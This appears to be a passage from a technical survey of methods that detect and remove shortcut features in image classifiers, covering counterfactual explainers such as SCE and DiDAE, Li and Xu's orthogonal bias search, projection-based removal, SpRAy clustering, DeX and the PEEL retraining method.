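The 2026 study by Bender, Kunz and colleagues repeated the Square comparison with four random seeds and a revised measure that penalises changing the dominant feature too often as well as too rarely, so ratios of 1.25 and 0.8 both score 80%. SCE averaged 81.5%, ACE 0.0%, DiME 31.6% (standard deviation 31.7 points) and FastDiME 55.3% (standard deviation 43.6 points). The results support the claim that these methods can miss the dominant feature, but they vary too much between seeds to firmly rank which methods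 miss it most.

### How much the lock contributes

Bender and colleagues also removed SCE's mechanisms one at a time on Square. The last column gives the repair gain, the share of the classifier's errors that disappears after retraining using the explanations.

| Version of SCE | Diversity | Repair gain |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 95.5 | 93.4% |
| Without the lock | 7.4 | 89.9% |
| Without sparsity | 6.5 | 68.7% |
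| Without the diffusion model | 74.8 | 32.8% |
| Without smoothing | 37.0 | 0.0% |

The lock accounts for nearly all the diversity but adds only 3.5 points to the repair gain, and even that addition is uncertain. In the 2026 repeat, the complete method averaged 90.6% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. The 89.9% result without a lock is within that normal variation, although the two experiments weren't identical.

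Locks may still be useful for repair despite this result. On Square, the shortcut is the dominant feature, and SCE had a dominant rate of 90.5% even without a lock, so the first explanation usually revealed what needed fixing and a second could add little. A lock should matter more when the bias is a secondary feature, like the lipstick, but these results don't cover that case.

The lock also depends on sparsity, since an explanation that changes most of the picture leaves the lock nothing specific to exclude. Without the penalty and the repainting, diversity fell as low as it did without the lock.

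SCE usually finds only one or two distinct explanations for a picture, perhaps because the remaining features are too weak to flip the prediction. In the four-feature example, if every feature runs from 0 to 1, lipstick and hair together can't flip it, so the search ends after the mouth and the teeth, and both explanations are smiles. A method that reported how far lipstick raised the score, even if the prediction didn't flip, could reveal the bias.

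Some classifiers may have no second explanation to find. In the 2026 repeat, SCE's diversity on Square averaged 73.3 across the four seeds with a standard deviation of 42.4, which would fit three seeds near 98 and one near 0. DiDAE, the study's new method, averaged 66.1 with a standard deviation of 38.3, which would fit three seeds near 88 and one near 0. If both methods failed on the same seed, a likely cause is a classifier that relied on the background alone.

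Other results also suggest that a lock uncovers little when a model relies on a very strong shortcut. Zeid and Bender trained a hair-colour classifier on data in which blond people were mostly women and dark-haired people mostly men. SCE's diversity was 45.6, barely above ACE's 43.2. With the ordinary hair-colour data, SCE scored 74.6 and ACE 47.3. Zeid and Bender attribute such drops to the model's reliance on a small set of dominant features.

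### Features that share the same pixels

A pixel lock can hide a lipstick bias because lipstick and smiles are in the same place. If the first explanation widens the mouth, the lock covers the lips as intended, but then no later explanation can change their colour to reveal the bias. The lock can also miss part of a smile. Smiling lifts the cheeks, and if the first explanation changed them too little to trigger the lock, the next one could change them further and repeat part of the smile.

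Bender, Kunz and colleagues acknowledge that SCE's mechanisms for sparse and diverse explanations fail when features overlap in the picture, for instance because one of them affects the whole image. Square suits SCE in this respect, since the square and the background don't overlap. On Camelyon17, where the colour of the tissue stain can affect the whole picture, SCE's diversity was 0.0 in the one run they report. The original paper reported 33.6, but it used a different network to measure the changes.

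DiDAE replaces the lock with a dictionary, a list of directions in the internal features of a large, general-purpose image network. Ideally, each direction stands for one concept, such as hair colour. DiDAE moves a picture's features along one direction as far as the range found in real data allows, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image. Because DiDAE edits concepts instead of regions, it can separately change two concepts that share pixels. It also doesn't need to keep a record of earlier explanations, since each one has its own direction.

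On a hair-colour classifier with a planted gender shortcut, DiDAE's diversity averaged 71.8, compared with 22.8 for a single run of SCE. As noted in the study, the comparison somewhat favours DiDAE because the same attribute labels shaped both its dictionary and the network that measured diversity. DiDAE produced about 14 explanations a second, while SCE took around 50 seconds for each.

Changing one concept at a time may not change the prediction when a classifier relies on two cues about equally. If DiDAE darkens a blond woman's hair, for example, her other features still count towards "blond". DiDAE flipped the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy for 58.9% of faces, while SCE did so for 96.5%. Some of SCE's lead may come from the unrealistic masks and textures, since these can also flip the copy's prediction.

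Not all the successors measure whether later explanations differ from the first. *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (Bechtoldt and Bender, 2026) applies the same general standards to graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. It measures sufficiency by how many edits change the answers of both the classifier and a separately trained copy, whereas a sufficient explanation in SCE had to be diverse. A method could get a perfect score by making the same kind of edit to every molecule, so the score can't show whether the method ever finds features other than the dominant one.

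DiDAE can also produce a ranked report for a whole classifier. It selects the dictionary directions that best predict the classifier's scores and generates an edited picture for each. It then counts how often the edit changes both the real classifier's answer and the intended feature, and ranks the directions by this count, highest first.

Bender, Kunz and colleagues tried this on four classifiers, two of which sorted photographs of vehicles. The target attribute came first for only one of those two, a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars. Its top direction changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence, and railway tracks and graffiti came second and third. Masking the strongest cue would have helped here. The other classifier distinguished fireboats from lifeboats, and the researchers had planted a shortcut by filtering the training pictures so that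 jets of water indicated a fireboat. The water jet came first, with 92 confirmed changes of prediction, so masking the strongest cue would have removed it.

Checking the edited pictures changed the fireboat list. A direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire" ranked second by predicted flips, with 309, but only 4 of those flips occurred in the finished pictures. The labels could also mislead. "Tracks" turned out to mean a view down a receding railway line, often with no car in it, and the classifier called the empty line a freight car.

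## Using human labels to set the trivial feature aside

DiVE uses a measure of influence to guess which latent factors make up the smile, and SCE's lock leaves trivial and non-trivial explanations to be sorted after they are generated. A developer could instead use human labels to define a smile for the method. This takes little extra work for a smile classifier, because its training pictures are already labelled "smiling" or "not smiling".

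Human labels help most when the dominant feature is a shortcut, as in the watermark classifier. Masking the most influential factor would hide the watermark, but a mask built from smile labels holds the mouth constant, so the search returns the watermark.

### Searching at right angles to the target

Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, use labels in this way. They don't edit one particular photograph. They look for a direction in a generative model's latent space that changes the classifier's output for many generated pictures. Each candidate bias is a hyperplane, the set of codes z for which

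w·z + o = 0

Codes on one side of the boundary might produce young faces, and codes on the other side old ones. The vector w is perpendicular to the boundary, and the offset o sets the boundary's position.

The search draws a random code, moves it onto the hyperplane, and then takes evenly spaced steps along w in both directions. The generator draws a picture at each step, and the classifier gives each picture a probability pᵢ. For N pictures, the search adjusts w and o to reduce

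L_V = −log [ (1/(N−1)) · Σᵢ |pᵢ₊₁ − pᵢ| ]

Li and Xu use six pictures for faces. If the probability climbs steadily from 0.1 to 0.9 across them, the average change from one picture to the next is 0.16 and the loss is 1.83. If it climbs only from 0.45 to 0.55, the average change is 0.02 and the loss is 3.91.

The probability doesn't have to cross 0.5 for a change to count. This is an advantage over SCE, which misses a lipstick effect too weak to flip the prediction. Li and Xu defend counting such small changes, partly because some systems rank pictures by their scores without applying a threshold.

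But the loss ignores the sign of each change, so it also rewards a probability that swings back and forth. Six pictures that alternate between 0.1 and 0.9 have an average change of 0.8 and a loss of only 0.22, much lower than the loss for the steady climb. A person would find it hard to name the attribute behind such a sequence.

On its own, L_V favours the target attribute, since few things move a smile classifier as much as a smile. Li and Xu call this the trivial solution and add a penalty against it:

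L_⊥ = w·w_t + Σₖ w·wₖ

Here w_t is the direction of the target attribute, and each wₖ is the direction of a bias the developer already knows about. Li and Xu learn these directions from labelled data. The search minimises L_V + λ·L_⊥, with λ set to 10 for simple pictures and 100 for faces.

The printed penalty is zero when w is at right angles to w_t, but negative when w points opposite to w_t. Reversing w_t produces the same pictures in the opposite order, so the formula rewards the trivial solution it should prevent. The penalty should use the absolute value or the square of each product. The experiments probably used one of these, because the resulting directions for faces were almost exactly at right angles to the target.

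### Does the search find a planted bias?

Li and Xu first tested the method on two datasets with known attributes, SmallNORB (photographs of toys under different lighting and from different angles) and dSprites (simple shapes). They trained each classifier on data where a second attribute, the planted bias, matched the target 90% of the time. They then compared the direction the search found with the directions of the bias and the target. The table gives the average cosines, ignoring their sign. A good method would find a direction whose cosine is high with the bias and low with the target.

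| Method | SmallNORB, bias | SmallNORB, target | dSprites, bias | dSprites, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single latent factors of a VAE | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Hessian Penalty | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Li and Xu, L_V only | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Li and Xu, with the penalty | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

The Hessian Penalty searches for separate directions in a generator without using the classifier. For this comparison, Li and Xu discarded the direction closest to the target and kept the remaining one that changed the classifier's output most.

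The penalty clearly steers the search away from the target, but these numbers don't support Li and Xu's conclusion that the method accurately discovers the bias. The generative models have ten latent dimensions, where a random direction has an average absolute cosine of about 0.26 with any fixed direction. The complete method's 0.23 and 0.17 are therefore no better than chance. A random direction at right angles to the target would average about 0.27 with the bias and 0 with the target, better than the method on both measures.

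Strengthening the planted bias also made almost no difference. When Li and Xu raised the match between the two attributes on SmallNORB from 75% to 99%, the cosine with the bias rose only from 0.23 to 0.25.

The search found directions that change the classifier's output. On SmallNORB, the output changed by an average of 0.13 per step, compared with 0.06 along the planted bias. Over 19 steps, these changes add up to about 2.5. An output between 0 and 1 that only rises can change by at most 1 in total, so if the outputs were probabilities, they must have swung back and forth, which the loss allows.

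The results for faces are better. Li and Xu searched for biases in two gender classifiers using two versions of StyleGAN, a generator with 512 latent dimensions. Nobody knew the classifiers' true biases, so Li and Xu used as the reference whichever of age, smile, eyeglasses and pose changed the output most. The cosines between the directions they found and this reference were 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 and 0.28, where chance is only about 0.04.

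Li and Xu then added those four attributes to the penalty and searched again. The new directions changed the lighting in some pictures and baldness or hair length in others. Ten people named the most noticeable change without knowing which method had made the pictures. For one combination of classifier and generator, 68% of their answers were baldness or hair length. For another, the most common answer was age, which the penalty was supposed to exclude.

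The method finds only one bias at a time. In a follow-up, *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks*, Li, Hoogs and Xu train a second network to look for several unknown biases of a classifier, again without bias labels.

### What projection removes along with the smile

A penalty discourages the search from using the smile direction. Projection removes that direction completely. If s is a vector of length 1 that points along the smile direction, the matrix

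P = I − s sᵀ

subtracts the part of any code that lies along s and leaves the rest alone.

Suppose a code has two dimensions, with the smile vector at (1, 0) and the lipstick vector at (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine is 0.6. Projection sets the first coordinate to zero, so the lipstick vector becomes (0, 0.8) and keeps 0.8 of its length. In general, a feature vector whose cosine with the smile vector is c keeps √(1 − c²) of its length. That is 0.44 at a cosine of 0.9 and 0.14 at 0.99.

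Projecting out the smile direction can change which bias looks stronger to the developer. In the four-feature example, lipstick has a weight of 1 and hair a weight of 0.5. If hair is at right angles to both smile and lipstick, one step along the hair direction adds 0.5 points. After projection, one step along the remaining lipstick direction adds 0.8 points if lipstick's cosine with the smile is 0.6, but only 0.44 if the cosine is 0.9. In the second case, hair looks like the stronger bias even though its weight is half that of lipstick.

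This is a serious limitation because a shortcut is by definition correlated with the label. If the smiling people in the generator's training pictures usually wear lipstick, the smile and lipstick directions may lie close together. Projection would then hide most strongly the bias that the classifier is most likely to have learned.

Repeating the projection can make this worse. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed iterative nullspace projection to remove an attribute from the internal features of language models. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier can predict the attribute. In the example, the first round leaves only the second coordinate. If smiling people wear more lipstick, that coordinate still helps predict a smile, so the second round removes it too, along with the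 remaining information about lipstick.

Elazar and colleagues (2021) used this kind of removal in amnesic probing, which tests whether a language model uses a property such as a word's part of speech. They removed the property and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A large change suggests that the model was using the property, but it could come from a correlated property that the projection also removed.

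Correlated labels distort the estimated direction of a feature even if the generator represents the two features separately. Delzer and Bender describe an estimate that divides the covariance between the internal features and a concept's label by the variance of the label. If smile lies at (1, 0) and lipstick at (0, 1), but the two have equal variances and a correlation of 0.6 in the labelled pictures, the estimated smile direction is (1, 0.6), so projecting it out also removes some of the lipstick feature.

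When the concept is a known shortcut, Delzer and Bender avoid this by estimating its direction from pictures of a single class, which keeps the target constant. A developer who wants a clean smile direction would have to compare smiling and unsmiling faces with equal amounts of lipstick. But that requires lipstick labels, and the developer doesn't yet suspect that lipstick matters.

Li and Xu anticipate the objection about correlated biases. They reply in part that their penalty is soft, so it still allows some correlation with the target. It allowed very little for faces, where the cosines with the target were at most 0.004. They also report that the search found baldness and hair length in StyleGAN's less entangled latent space but not in its original one, which suggests that a less entangled space helps. Training the generator on other data could also help, if smiling and lipstick are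 less correlated in that data.

Li and Xu's most promising suggestion is to use a generator that can produce only one value of the target attribute. A generator trained only on unsmiling faces should rarely produce a smile, so the search wouldn't need a penalty and lipstick would keep its full length. They tried this with generators that each produce one kind of object or scene. With the cat generator, they found that the classifier responded to the shade of the fur, and with the tower generator, that it responded to whether the tower looked like the Eiffel Tower. This approach requires a separate generator for each value of the target.

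### Sorting a list of features

People can also sort the features after a method has listed them. Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi (2022) did this in *Salient ImageNet*, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each class they studied, they picked the neurons that contributed most to a network's predictions. Workers looked at the pictures that activated each neuron most strongly, with the relevant regions highlighted, and judged whether the feature was "core", meaning part of the object, or "spurious".

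Neuhaus and colleagues (2023), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, sorted combinations of neurons instead. They used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which a network's features vary within a class, then had people decide which were spurious. They also collected photographs that contained a spurious feature but not the object, to test whether classifiers would still predict the class.

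Neither method assumes that the strongest feature is legitimate. A person would call a watermark spurious and a wing a core feature of a bird, wherever each ranked. The methods also don't need to project anything out, so a spurious feature that is closely correlated with the object can stay on the list.

However, the list has to be short enough for people to read, so it may leave out a weak feature. It may also leave out a bias spread over many small features, although combining neurons could help if those features vary together.

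### Sorting heat maps with SpRAy

SpRAy, the method that clusters heat maps, gives people groups of pictures to sort. According to Delzer and Bender, it works as follows:

1. Make a heat map for every picture. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the usual method, passes the classifier's score back through the network so that the pixels' contributions add up to the score.
2. Connect each heat map to the k others most like it. A common measure of similarity is exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²), where hᵢ and hⱼ are two heat maps and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance.
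3. Use the eigenvectors of the resulting network to give each heat map a short list of coordinates, and cluster the heat maps by those coordinates.
4. Have a person look at the clusters and decide which strategy each one represents.

Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits. They coloured half of the zeros red and left all the remaining digits white. The heat maps for the zeros formed two clusters, one where the classifier relied on the colour and one where it relied on the shape. A person can label two clusters much faster than thousands of digits.

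SCE's pixel lock can't separate a colour cast from a texture that covers the same pixels. SpRAy may be able to, because it can also use relevance maps from deeper layers, where the network may represent the two separately.

The method had trouble with the rare groups in Delzer and Bender's study. In most of their datasets, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of one or both classes. That left a minority group, such as smiling faces with a faint watermark, with 8 of the 800 training pictures and 2 of the 200 validation pictures. If k is 10, each of the 8 heat maps has only 7 others from its own group to connect to, so at least 3 of its connections lead to other groups. A smaller k avoids this but makes the network more sensitive to noise.

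Complex shortcuts were another problem because, as Delzer and Bender explain, their heat maps don't fall into clear clusters. In the blond hair task, the shortcut was gender, which a classifier can recognise from beards, make-up, hairstyles, and the shape of the chin or eyebrows.

A weak bias that affects every picture could be even harder to find. If a smile classifier always relied mostly on the mouth and a little on lipstick, all its heat maps would look much alike, so there would be no separate lipstick cluster to label.

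### Naming the features in words

In *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, Baia and Cavallaro (2025) ask people to sort words. Their method, DeX, explains why a classifier labels a photograph as too private to share. One model describes the photograph, and another reduces the description to tags such as "woman" and "romantic moment". DeX then tests every combination of up to three tags, which makes 175 combinations for ten tags.

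DeX doesn't draw an edited picture. It uses a network that represents images and text in the same space, and computes

x̂ = x − e_c

where x represents the photograph and e_c is a vector of length 1 for the tags. To get e_c, DeX subtracts the representation of a neutral phrase, such as "a photo of object", from that of a phrase containing the tags. If the classifier's answer for x̂ is "public", the tags are a counterfactual explanation. DeX keeps up to three explanations that offer a good balance between a confident new answer and a small change, and that differ from one another.

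Baia and Cavallaro found at least one such explanation for 99.4% of the correctly classified private photographs in the PrivacyAlert dataset and 92% of those in VISPR. With so many combinations, some flips may happen by chance. When they instead tried 200 random changes per photograph, the model's answer flipped for 22% of the PrivacyAlert photographs and 46% of the VISPR ones. Requiring the new answer to have a confidence of at least 0.7 reduced these figures to 3% and 26%, so a confident flip is better evidence on PrivacyAlert than on VISPR.

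The edits are also large, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.64 between the original and edited representations, or an angle of roughly 50 degrees. DeX subtracts a vector of the same length however prominent the concept is, and this also weakens related concepts. For example, removing "baby" from one image made it less similar to "one year old".

DeX can still return the strongest cue, but a person can quickly sort the words it returns. In PrivacyAlert, most of the explanations concerned nudity and intimate moments, which many people would consider part of what "private" means. In VISPR, they also included cars, documents and smartphones. DeX sometimes had trouble when the tags left out the people in a photograph, and Baia and Cavallaro suspect a less obvious bias, that the presence of people may be enough to make a photograph count as private in the dataset.

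The list can only contain features that the two models name. They would probably name a wedding dress but might omit a small watermark or a slight colour cast. The names can also be wrong. A separate image tagger confirmed only 75–77% of the tags in DeX's explanations.

Letting people choose the concepts gives them more control, but they have to think of the right ones. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (Shukla, 2025) describes CAVLI, which measures how much a classifier relies on a concept that someone has defined with example pictures. If someone suspects that a cow classifier uses grassland, they can use CAVLI to measure how much the regions that look most like grassland overlap with the regions that matter most to the prediction.

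### What the labels cost

Fixing the target attribute may require no new labels, since the classifier's training labels can be used to find that attribute's direction. Li and Xu's penalty needs separate labels for each known bias. CelebA already has labels for forty attributes, but a hospital with a new collection of X-rays may have none.

Sorting a list takes more work, though far less than labelling every picture. Judging five features for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would take 5,000 decisions, or 15,000 if three people judged each feature, whereas labelling every training picture would take more than a million.

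DiVE's masks don't require human judgements, but they can't show whether a feature is a mouth or a watermark. A few thousand judgements seem worth collecting to make that distinction when a model might rely mostly on a shortcut. They are harder to justify for an ordinary smile classifier, where an influence score would often lead to the same conclusion.

Some features are hard even for people to label as core or spurious. Li and Xu's search showed that a bedroom classifier responds to the number of beds. One person might call this feature core because a bed is good evidence of a bedroom, while another might call it spurious because a room with one bed is as much a bedroom as a room with two.

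## Retraining the model without the cue and searching again

Masks, locks and smile labels restrict the search for an explanation but leave the classifier unchanged. A developer can also find a shortcut, retrain the classifier to ignore it, and explain the new model. If a watermark no longer affects the score, changing it doesn't help the search, and the developer doesn't have to work out which pixels or latent factors it occupies.

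Retraining without the cue only makes sense if the cue is a shortcut. A smile classifier that ignored smiles would be useless, so somebody still has to specify which cue is the target attribute, which can't be determined from the training data. Suppose a mouth and a watermark both predict the label "smiling". *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) considers the pictures where two such cues disagree. On those pictures, a classifier's accuracy if the label is about mouths and its accuracy if the label is about watermarks always add up to 100%, so a classifier that does well under one reading must do badly under the other.

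### How PEEL finds and removes shortcuts

Alavi's method, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), tests kinds of edit, such as "swap the background", on many pictures at once:

1. Propose edits that should leave the label unchanged.
2. Apply each edit to pictures held back from training. A validator, usually another model, rejects results that seem to have changed the target attribute.
3. Measure how far each edit moves the classifier's score on average, and keep the edits that move it significantly more than irrelevant ones such as mirroring or cropping.
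4. Audit a small sample of each remaining edit, and drop any edit that changes the target attribute too often.
5. Retrain the model with the surviving edits applied at random to the training pictures, then test the new model. Stop when no new edit passes.

The paper is a single-author preprint. Alavi declares heavy use of generative AI to develop the theory, draft the proofs, design the experiments, write the code and interpret the results, and reports reviewing all of this work. The main results for the linear model are short enough to check by hand, but the experimental figures can't be checked that way and deserve more caution until someone else repeats the experiments.

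### Salience and the order of discovery

In Alavi's simplified model, each picture contains a core cue, which is the target attribute, and several shortcuts. Every cue points to one class or the other. A shortcut points to the correct class with some probability ρ in the training data, and the cues are independent of one another within each class. Logistic regression then learns a score that is just a sum, to which each cue adds or subtracts

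salience = log( ρ / (1 − ρ) )

A cue that is right 95% of the time has a salience of 2.94, and one that is right half the time has a salience of 0. PEEL replaces the shortcut with a coin toss and retrains the model. The shortcut is then right only half the time, so the model stops using it. Alavi calls this covering the shortcut.

PEEL measures a shortcut's salience by randomising it and recording how far the score moves. The shortcut reverses half the time, which switches its contribution between +s and −s, a change of 2s. It stays the same the other half, so the average change is s. Ranking edits by how far they move the score is therefore the same as ranking shortcuts by salience, and covering the top one each time removes them from most to least salient.

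In this model, though, a second search adds nothing. Covering one shortcut doesn't change the salience of the others, so the first search already ranks all of them. PEEL's algorithm therefore covers every edit that passes the test in the same round. A second search can still help if the first list of candidates was incomplete, or if the cues aren't independent, as when a strong cue keeps a network from learning a weaker one.

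### Four shortcuts, then eight

To test PEEL on a neural network, Alavi took photographs of cats and dogs and added a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each of these four shortcuts matched the label 95% of the time. An ordinary network reached 99.2% accuracy on new pictures with the same correlations, but 0.0% on the worst of the sixteen combinations of helpful and misleading shortcuts.

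PEEL found all four shortcuts in every run. Its ranking of them had a correlation of 0.96 with their measured salience, where 1 is a perfect match. After retraining, accuracy on the worst combination was 71.3%, close to the roughly 73% that a network could reach from the animals alone. The experiment tests how well PEEL ranks and removes shortcuts that are already on its list of candidates. It doesn't test whether PEEL could find shortcuts missing from the list, because the list included exact edits for all four.

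Retraining only the last layer gave 19.0%, because the network had never learned to recognise the animals properly. On a dataset of birds, where the network had been pretrained on a large image collection, the same method reached 95.7%, compared with 98.2% for full retraining. This fits the mixed results Kirichenko and colleagues got when they tried to recover unused features.

PEEL uses a margin test, which measures how far an edit moves the score. A flip test, which checks whether the edit changes the predicted class, can miss shortcuts that support the same prediction. Suppose the core has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts have 0.8 each. When all three agree, the score is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut alone lowers it to 1.0, which leaves the prediction unchanged, so the flip test detects neither. But when both shortcuts point to the wrong class, the score is −0.6 and the model gets the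 picture wrong.

This also happened in practice when Alavi added four more shortcuts to the cats and dogs dataset. A flip test found nothing in 3 of 5 runs, because the other seven shortcuts outweighed the one it reversed. The margin test found all eight shortcuts.

A margin test is only as reliable as the irrelevant edits it uses for comparison. In some of Alavi's later experiments, these were slight changes in brightness and blur, while the real edits replaced whole backgrounds. The test pictures also had unusually high or low scores, which almost any large edit would move towards the middle. When Alavi tried placebo edits, such as replacing one forest with another, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30. It also confirmed 9 of 28 edits that the retrained models had learned to ignore, which could lead a developer to keep trying to remove shortcuts that are gone. With placebos as the comparison,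 both numbers fell to zero, though Alavi chose this remedy after seeing the results.

### A watermark that appeared in the second round

A version called MD-PEEL generates its own candidate cues. It compares pictures that the classifier gets wrong, or nearly wrong, with those the classifier is most confident about. A second model describes the pictures in words, and a language model turns the differences between the descriptions into candidates, such as "a forest background".

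Alavi ran MD-PEEL on Waterbirds-2S, a set of bird photographs with two shortcuts. The background matched the type of bird 95% of the time, and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. In four of the five runs, the first round confirmed both shortcuts. In the fifth, it confirmed only the background, and the watermark was found after the model had been retrained to ignore backgrounds. Covering the watermark as well raised accuracy on the worst group from 93.5% to 98.1%.

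Alavi presents this as what the theory predicts, but the theory is about how candidates rank. In that run, MD-PEEL hadn't proposed a watermark in the first round, so there was no watermark candidate to rank. More likely, the model's mistakes pointed to the watermark more clearly once the background errors were gone.

The case still shows that a second search can be worthwhile, but it was the only one of 11 runs on three datasets in which a later round found a new shortcut.

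### The Whac-A-Mole effect

Removing one shortcut can make a model's errors from another worse, as Li, Evtimov and colleagues documented in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023). In Alavi's linear model, this is because a shortcut that happens to favor the right answer helps offset one that favors a wrong answer.

Suppose the core has a salience of 2, shortcut A has 1.5 and shortcut B has 3. The margin is the total salience of the cues that point to the right class minus the total salience of those that don't. If A points to the right class and B points to the wrong one, the margin is 2 + 1.5 − 3 = 0.5, and the model is correct because the margin is above zero. The table gives the margin for every combination.

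| | Neither misleads | Only A misleads | Only B misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 6.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| **A neutralised** | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| **B neutralised** | 3.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| **Both neutralised** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Neutralising A makes the model fail on the group in which only B misleads, because the model needed A to get that group right. If B is neutralised first, the model gets every group right without any change to A. In general, the model gets every group right once the core feature's salience exceeds the combined salience of the remaining shortcuts.

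Neutralising the strongest shortcut first is the quickest way to make the model classify every group correctly, but the model can start misclassifying some groups along the way. In one of Alavi's examples, the core has a salience of 1.39 and three shortcuts have 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41. When only the 1.99 shortcut misleads, the margin is 2.74. Neutralising the strongest shortcut lowers that margin to −0.20, so the model now gets this group wrong. Neutralising the top two makes every group correct.

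The lowest margin in each row of the table never falls as more shortcuts are neutralised, and Alavi proves this for the linear model in general. A developer who checks only the worst group would therefore see steady progress and miss the damage to other groups.

UrbanCars, a photo dataset built by Li, Evtimov and colleagues, shows the effect. The task is to tell city cars from country cars by their body type, but the background and a nearby object each match the label in 95% of the training pictures. Alavi cites Li, Evtimov and colleagues as reporting 97.6% accuracy for ordinary training on the usual mix of pictures. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower when the background didn't match the label, 11.2 points when the object didn't, and 69.2 points when neither did. Alavi's own runs compare ordinary training with PEEL and with Just Train Twice (JTT), which trains a model once, then again with extra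 weight on the pictures it got wrong.

| | Ordinary training | JTT | PEEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the usual mix | 98.5% | 92.2% | 97.3% |
| Gap when the background misleads | −8.3 | −1.2 | −0.5 |
| Gap when the object misleads | −10.1 | −16.4 | −2.1 |
| Gap when both mislead | −61.4 | −16.5 | +0.5 |

JTT nearly closes the background gap, but it widens the object gap and lowers overall accuracy. As a result, it gets about 76% of the pictures with a misleading object right, compared with 88% for ordinary training. When both cues mislead, accuracy rises from 37% with ordinary training to 76% with JTT. Which method is better depends on the pictures the model will be used on.

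JTT doesn't target the background specifically, so Waterbirds-2S is a cleaner test of the explanation. Covering only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where the watermark was misleading. Covering only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where the background was misleading. With both covered, accuracy on the worst group was 98.2%.

### Edits that change the label

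Retraining depends on edits that don't change the target attribute. If an edit meant to remove a watermark also erases the smile, and the picture is still labeled "smiling", the model learns not to rely on the mouth.

Alavi calculates how many such mistakes the linear model can tolerate. If the core is right with probability p in the original data, every group stays correct as long as the share of bad edits is below

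δ* = ( p − σ(R) ) / ( 2p − 1 )

Here R is the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts, and σ converts it to a probability, as it would a classifier's score. In the Whac-A-Mole example, the core has a salience of 2, so it is right 88.1% of the time. With B covered and A left alone, R is 1.5 and the limit is 8.3%, the point at which bad edits make the core no more reliable than A. Covering both shortcuts raises the limit to 50%.

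Networks can fail with even fewer bad edits. On Waterbirds-2S with only the background covered, accuracy on the worst group fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits were bad. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10%. Correcting for the unequal numbers of land and water birds lowered the prediction to 3%, which fits the result better, but Alavi derived this correction after the first prediction had failed.

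The margin test can't screen out these edits, because changing the target attribute also moves the score. PEEL's candidates for Waterbirds-2S included pasting in a bird of the other class without changing the label. This edit is the equivalent of a trivial explanation, and it passed the margin test, as did the background and the watermark. The audit then dropped it because all 50 sampled edits had changed the bird. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it. PEEL therefore relies on an auditor, human or not, that can recognise the target attribute. The audits in these experiments used known ground truth or a second model, never people.

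### Edits from an image generator

The best results above come from exact edits. Alavi assembled the Waterbirds-2S pictures from separate birds, backgrounds and watermarks, so it was easy to swap one part without changing the rest. Ordinary photographs aren't assembled from separate parts, so a developer would have to edit them with an image generator. The table shows accuracy on the worst group.

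| Dataset | Ordinary training | MD-PEEL, exact edits | MD-PEEL, generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-2S | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA, blond hair | 44.8% | not available | 42.8% |

Generated edits rarely damaged the bird or car, but they often failed to change the shortcut. Only 14% to 43% of the edits the validator accepted changed the true type of background. In a trial of three image editors, none added or removed a watermark in more than 9% of attempts.

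The method failed on CelebA, the dataset closest to the smile examples. MD-PEEL correctly flagged gender as a possible cue for the hair-colour classifier. But the generator had difficulty changing a person's gender without also changing their hair or identity, so the audit dropped the edit in one run, and two other runs ended with no usable edits. The language model used to filter out differences that belonged to the target attribute also failed to remove "blonde hair", which the classifier was meant to detect.

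### Counterfactual knowledge distillation

PEEL needs a list of edits before it can test anything. Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) gets its edits from counterfactual explanations, so the classifier determines what changes.

Bender, Anders and colleagues (2023) developed the method in *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* while working on microscope pictures of rat ovaries. A model had to sort follicles, the small sacs that contain egg cells, into "primordial" and "growing". The two types differ in the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Heat maps showed that the model wasn't using the cell layers as expected, but not what it used instead. Counterfactuals made the follicles larger or smaller, which suggested that the model was using size.

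CFKD repairs such a model in four steps:

1. Generate a counterfactual for each picture.
2. Ask a teacher, either a person or another model, whether the target attribute really changed. If so, the counterfactual is true. If only something else changed, it is false.
3. Add the false counterfactuals to the training data with their original labels.
4. Retrain the model, and repeat if necessary.

For example, a smile classifier may rely on a watermark. Its counterfactual for a smiling face might have a fainter watermark but the same mouth. The teacher labels this picture "smiling" because the person is still smiling, and the picture is added to the training data. Smiling faces with faint watermarks were rare in that data before, so each addition weakens the link between the watermark and the label.

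The 2023 version also added true counterfactuals, with their new labels. Delzer and Bender discard them because they usually resemble pictures that are already common in the training data. The 2023 version pushed each counterfactual past the decision boundary, to a confidence of 0.8, because examples right on the boundary would hardly move it. A counterfactual may therefore need to change the picture more to help repair a model than to explain it.

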